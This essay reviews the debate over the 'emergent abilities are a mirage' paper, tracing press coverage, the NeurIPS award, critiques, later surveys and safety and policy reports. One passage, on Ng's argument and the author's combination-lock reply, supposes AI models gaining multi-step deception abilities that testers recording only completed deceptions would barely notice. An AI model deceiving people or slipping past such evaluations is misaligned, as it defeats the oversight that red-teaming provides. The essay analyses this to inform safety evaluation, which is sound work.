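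The abstract comes in two versions. On the website of NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, it reads "alleged emergent abilities evaporate" under different metrics or better statistics. The version in the published proceedings omits "alleged" and reads "emergent abilities disappear". Both versions add that such abilities "may not be a fundamental property of scaling AI models". Someone who read only the abstract and the captions could easily conclude that the whole phenomenon was an illusion, because the disclaimer is on page nine.

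### Stanford's article

Stanford HAI, an institute at the paper's own university, published *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) on 8 May, ten days after the preprint. The article went further than the paper, turning the question in the paper's title into a statement. More than 1,000 technology leaders had recently signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on large AI experiments, partly because of "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". Katharine Miller, who wrote the article, suggested that the paper might resolve that concern. She concluded that nobody needs to worry about "accidentally stumbling onto artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can.

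Schaeffer's remarks in the article are nearly as strong. He says the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric", which rules out the exceptions the conference paper allows. He adds that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming".

Miller also reports that 25 of 29 metrics showed no emergence, whereas the conference paper lists 39 metrics. She was describing the preprint, so the count may have changed later, or she may have made a mistake. Her statement that the 25 metrics revealed "continuous, linear growth" matters more, because Schaeffer and colleagues report only that they found no jumps under most metrics. BIG-Bench uses many of those metrics for very few tasks.

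The conclusion about artificial general intelligence does not follow from the paper's evidence. A tester can track progress in addition by counting correct digits, but nobody has a comparable measure that would show smooth progress toward general intelligence. The team's curves also came from finished models, and the team had not used them to forecast anything.

Gradual improvement with size can also look abrupt to people who see only the released models. In the worked example from the derivation, exact-match accuracy is 0.7% at 1 billion parameters and 45% at 100 billion. If a developer releases those two models a year apart, the public sees a leap, even if accuracy rises smoothly between those sizes. To see the improvement coming, someone has to test the sizes in between, and usually only the developer can.

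Schaeffer also told Miller that there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". That fairly describes what he had found, but he and his co-authors had not looked for such evidence, since they compared scores and did not examine how the parts of a network work together.

### The award and the press

In December 2023, NeurIPS named the mirage paper one of two outstanding papers in its main track, out of 3,540 accepted papers and 13,300 submissions. Globerson, Saenko and colleagues (2023), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*, reprint the abstract but give no reasons for the choice, so it is unclear whether the committee was endorsing the derivation, the experiments or the broader suggestion that emergence might be an illusion. The prizes didn't favour one side of the dispute, since Colin Raffel, a co-author of the emergence paper, and Boaz Barak, who had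 argued that not all emergent abilities are a mirage, shared a runner-up award for a different paper.

Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) gave more space to doubts. In it, Koyejo, the mirage paper's senior author, said that strong claims of emergence come as much from how researchers measure as from what the models are doing, which was a milder claim than Schaeffer had made to Stanford.

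Alex Tamkin, a research scientist at Anthropic, praised how the paper breaks down multi-step tasks, but said, "We can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage." He argued that earlier studies had found jumps in one-step predictions and under continuous metrics. Du's and Zhao's teams have since trained models whose results strengthen the evidence for his position.

Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected that the paper does not explain which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, so the abilities are "still unpredictable". The objection is a little harsh on the arithmetic results, because the formula gives the expected effect of longer answers on accuracy. It is a good objection to the account of multiple choice, which cannot be used to predict whether many questions will cross the threshold together.

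Xia "Ben" Hu of Rice University expected the "mirage" explanation to fail for future models because he thought they would inevitably borrow knowledge from other tasks and models. Such borrowing could produce real jumps in ability, but the article gives no evidence that it will.

That year, Miranda told AIhub that some work gets overhyped and that overclaiming may not be productive. He hoped the paper would make people more sceptical of what they see reported. The same scepticism applies to Stanford's account of his work.

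### Opposite lessons from the same idea

Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, used the paper to argue against fears that AI will suddenly become dangerous. In a 2024 letter, *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, he compares exact-match scoring to a combination lock, which opens only when every digit is right. He infers that abilities such as deception will grow gradually, giving people plenty of time to spot problems. As an example, he describes a game of hide-and-seek in which his five-year-old daughter told her younger brother to lie about her hiding place, but whispered so loudly that Ng heard her.

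The combination lock analogy can also support the opposite worry. A successful deception may need many steps to go right, and one mistake may be enough to expose it. If it takes ten independent steps and a model's chance of getting each one right rises from 70% to 95%, its chance of completing the deception rises from about 3% to 60%. Testers who record only completed deceptions would get little warning. They would get more by measuring each step, provided they know what the steps are. Ng's optimism is conditional on continued monitoring and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. But the mirage paper did not study deception, so it cannot show that such tests would detect the early signs.

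Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both at Princeton, took nearly the opposite view of predictability in a 2024 post on their blog, AI Snake Oil, while arguing that scaling alone would almost certainly not lead to artificial general intelligence. They wrote that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts the next word, whereas users care about emergent abilities, which follow no known law. They accepted in a footnote that a smoothly changing metric would make these abilities predictable, but they thought such metrics were hard to find, especially for tasks that combine several skills.

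Ng and the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor were all playing down dramatic predictions about AI, but Ng relied on new abilities being predictable, while Narayanan and Kapoor relied on their being unpredictable. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, nobody can assume that more scale will bring useful new abilities or rule out that it will bring a dangerous one. They called the abilities that the next tenfold increase in scale would bring "anyone's guess". That was too pessimistic for tests chosen in advance, since Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto forecast results on several such tests the same year.

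### Surveys and textbooks since 2025

Later reviews tend to reach mixed conclusions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. It cites sharp changes that researchers have observed in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples, and inside models during training. It says researchers do not yet know which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

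Berti and colleagues are more critical of the mirage paper. They object to the logarithmic vertical axis on the plot that shows GPT-3's exact-match accuracy on arithmetic improving smoothly. On that axis, a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same height as a rise from 0.1% to 1%, and they ask whether the larger rise isn't a significant jump. The gain is large, but a large gain can lie on a smooth and predictable curve, so their objection concerns the size of the improvement and doesn't settle whether anyone could have foreseen it.

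Their survey also covers newer evidence, which is mixed. Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text that included a small share of invented biographies. Below a critical share, a model memorised almost none of the biographies, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. They found a similar threshold in model size, and both thresholds remained when they measured loss, a continuous metric.

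Sun and Wang (2025) found no sharp transition with size on any of 12 benchmarks. They used public leaderboard results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on the other six. Their result is weak evidence against jumps within a single model family. The leaderboard mixes models from many developers, which may jump at different sizes, and the statistical method fits smooth curves, which tend to blur a sudden step.

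Berti and colleagues then adopt a standard from *Large Language Models and Emergence*, in which Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue that researchers cannot tell whether an ability is emergent from any accuracy curve, smooth or abrupt. They would have to find a simplified description of the network's internal workings that explains the behaviour without reference to individual weights. Berti and colleagues note that most of the 137 abilities on Jason Wei's list remain untested by this standard. Outsiders cannot apply it to PaLM because they have never had its weights.

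The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, goes further and argues that the debates over metrics and loss thresholds miss what emergence is. He calls an ability emergent if it belongs to the network as a whole and not to any of its parts. A network's ability to recognise cats, for example, is spread across its weights, and no single neuron has it. Such an ability could develop slowly and predictably, so Havlík can be right about emergence without contradicting the mirage paper. But he also makes the empirical claim that it is practically impossible to predict when a network will gain a new ability, and the successful forecasts on open models count against this.

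Research papers on other subjects often cite both sides briefly. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) calls the nature of these transitions "debated", then turns to how many skills an AI agent can choose among. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) cites both the worry about sudden dangerous abilities and the finding that some jumps disappear under continuous metrics. It describes its own results as consistent with a sudden transition but covering too few model sizes to be conclusive.

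The finding can change when later papers restate it. Hong and Hong call the critique "foundational" for their work and chose continuous measurements in response to it. But they write that Schaeffer and colleagues replotted results using measures such as cross-entropy and found mostly smooth scaling across model families. The mirage paper reports no cross-entropy for the language models it tested. It assumes that loss falls smoothly, and Hong and Hong present this assumption, the least secure in the argument, as a result.

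The critique also appears in teaching material. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook for a graduate course, gives the 2022 definition alongside the objection. In his monograph, Zhao recommends checking the metric first in any claim of emergence. He also recommends separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, removing worked examples from them, and looking for internal changes that come before the visible jump. He writes that a claim is stronger if it survives these checks. They are more useful than a general verdict on whether emergence is real, because researchers can apply them to one ability at a time.

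### Safety and policy documents

Governments have received a more cautious message than readers of Stanford's article. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that specific capabilities "can emerge unpredictably even as overall performance improves steadily". More than 100 experts contributed to the review, which is meant to inform policymakers. Rishi Bommasani, a co-author of the emergence paper, and Kapoor belonged to its writing group, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. Bengio and colleagues add that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are and cannot yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. The review came out in February 2026, nine months before van Adrichem and colleagues published their thousandfold forecast.

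The example Bengio and colleagues give does not quite match the original claim. They describe models that became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, instead of improving gradually with scale. A new prompt can have that effect on a single model without any change in its size. Wei and colleagues counted a prompting technique as emergent only if it failed to help smaller models, and the example leaves out that condition. No metric would have let researchers predict the improvement before someone thought of the prompt.

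Google DeepMind's safety plan relies on an assumption that sounds much closer to the mirage paper. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will improve fairly smoothly as computing power, research effort and data increase. This assumption lets DeepMind plan by extrapolating from current systems. But the evidence DeepMind has in mind comes from broad benchmarks, which can hide a jump on any one task. If a benchmark averages 100 equally weighted tasks and a model goes from 0% to 100% on one of them, the average rises by only one point. A safety team worried about a particular dangerous ability would still need a separate test for it.

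The assumption does not imply slow progress either. The same plan describes explosive growth in the near future as plausible. Capabilities could keep pace with computing power and research effort while both increased very quickly, leaving people little time to respond.

### How much agreement there is

Researchers on both sides accept that a strict metric can make gradual progress look sudden. BIG-Bench's creators and Wei and colleagues had both raised this possibility in 2022, before the mirage paper. Schaeffer and colleagues made the idea precise enough for anyone to check, which is a better reason to believe it than the paper's NeurIPS award.

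Evidence also supports the widespread view that metrics do not explain every jump. Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed for this in their disclaimer but had no confirmed example. Later researchers trained their own models and found jumps under continuous metrics, so reviewers can now cite experiments, whereas Tamkin had to rely on a general impression of the literature.

The award probably did more to attract readers to the paper than to persuade them of its argument. Ng and AIhub both mention the award when they introduce the paper, and neither discusses the later objections. Berti and colleagues, writing for specialists, go through the experiments one by one and reject several of the conclusions.

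Some of the disagreement has faded only because people now ask different questions. A reader could accept DeepMind's assumption about general capabilities and Krakauer's demand for an internal mechanism without deciding whether GPT-3 suddenly learned to add. There is still no agreement on Schaeffer's assurance that people should be able to see artificial general intelligence coming, and none of the later experiments tested it.
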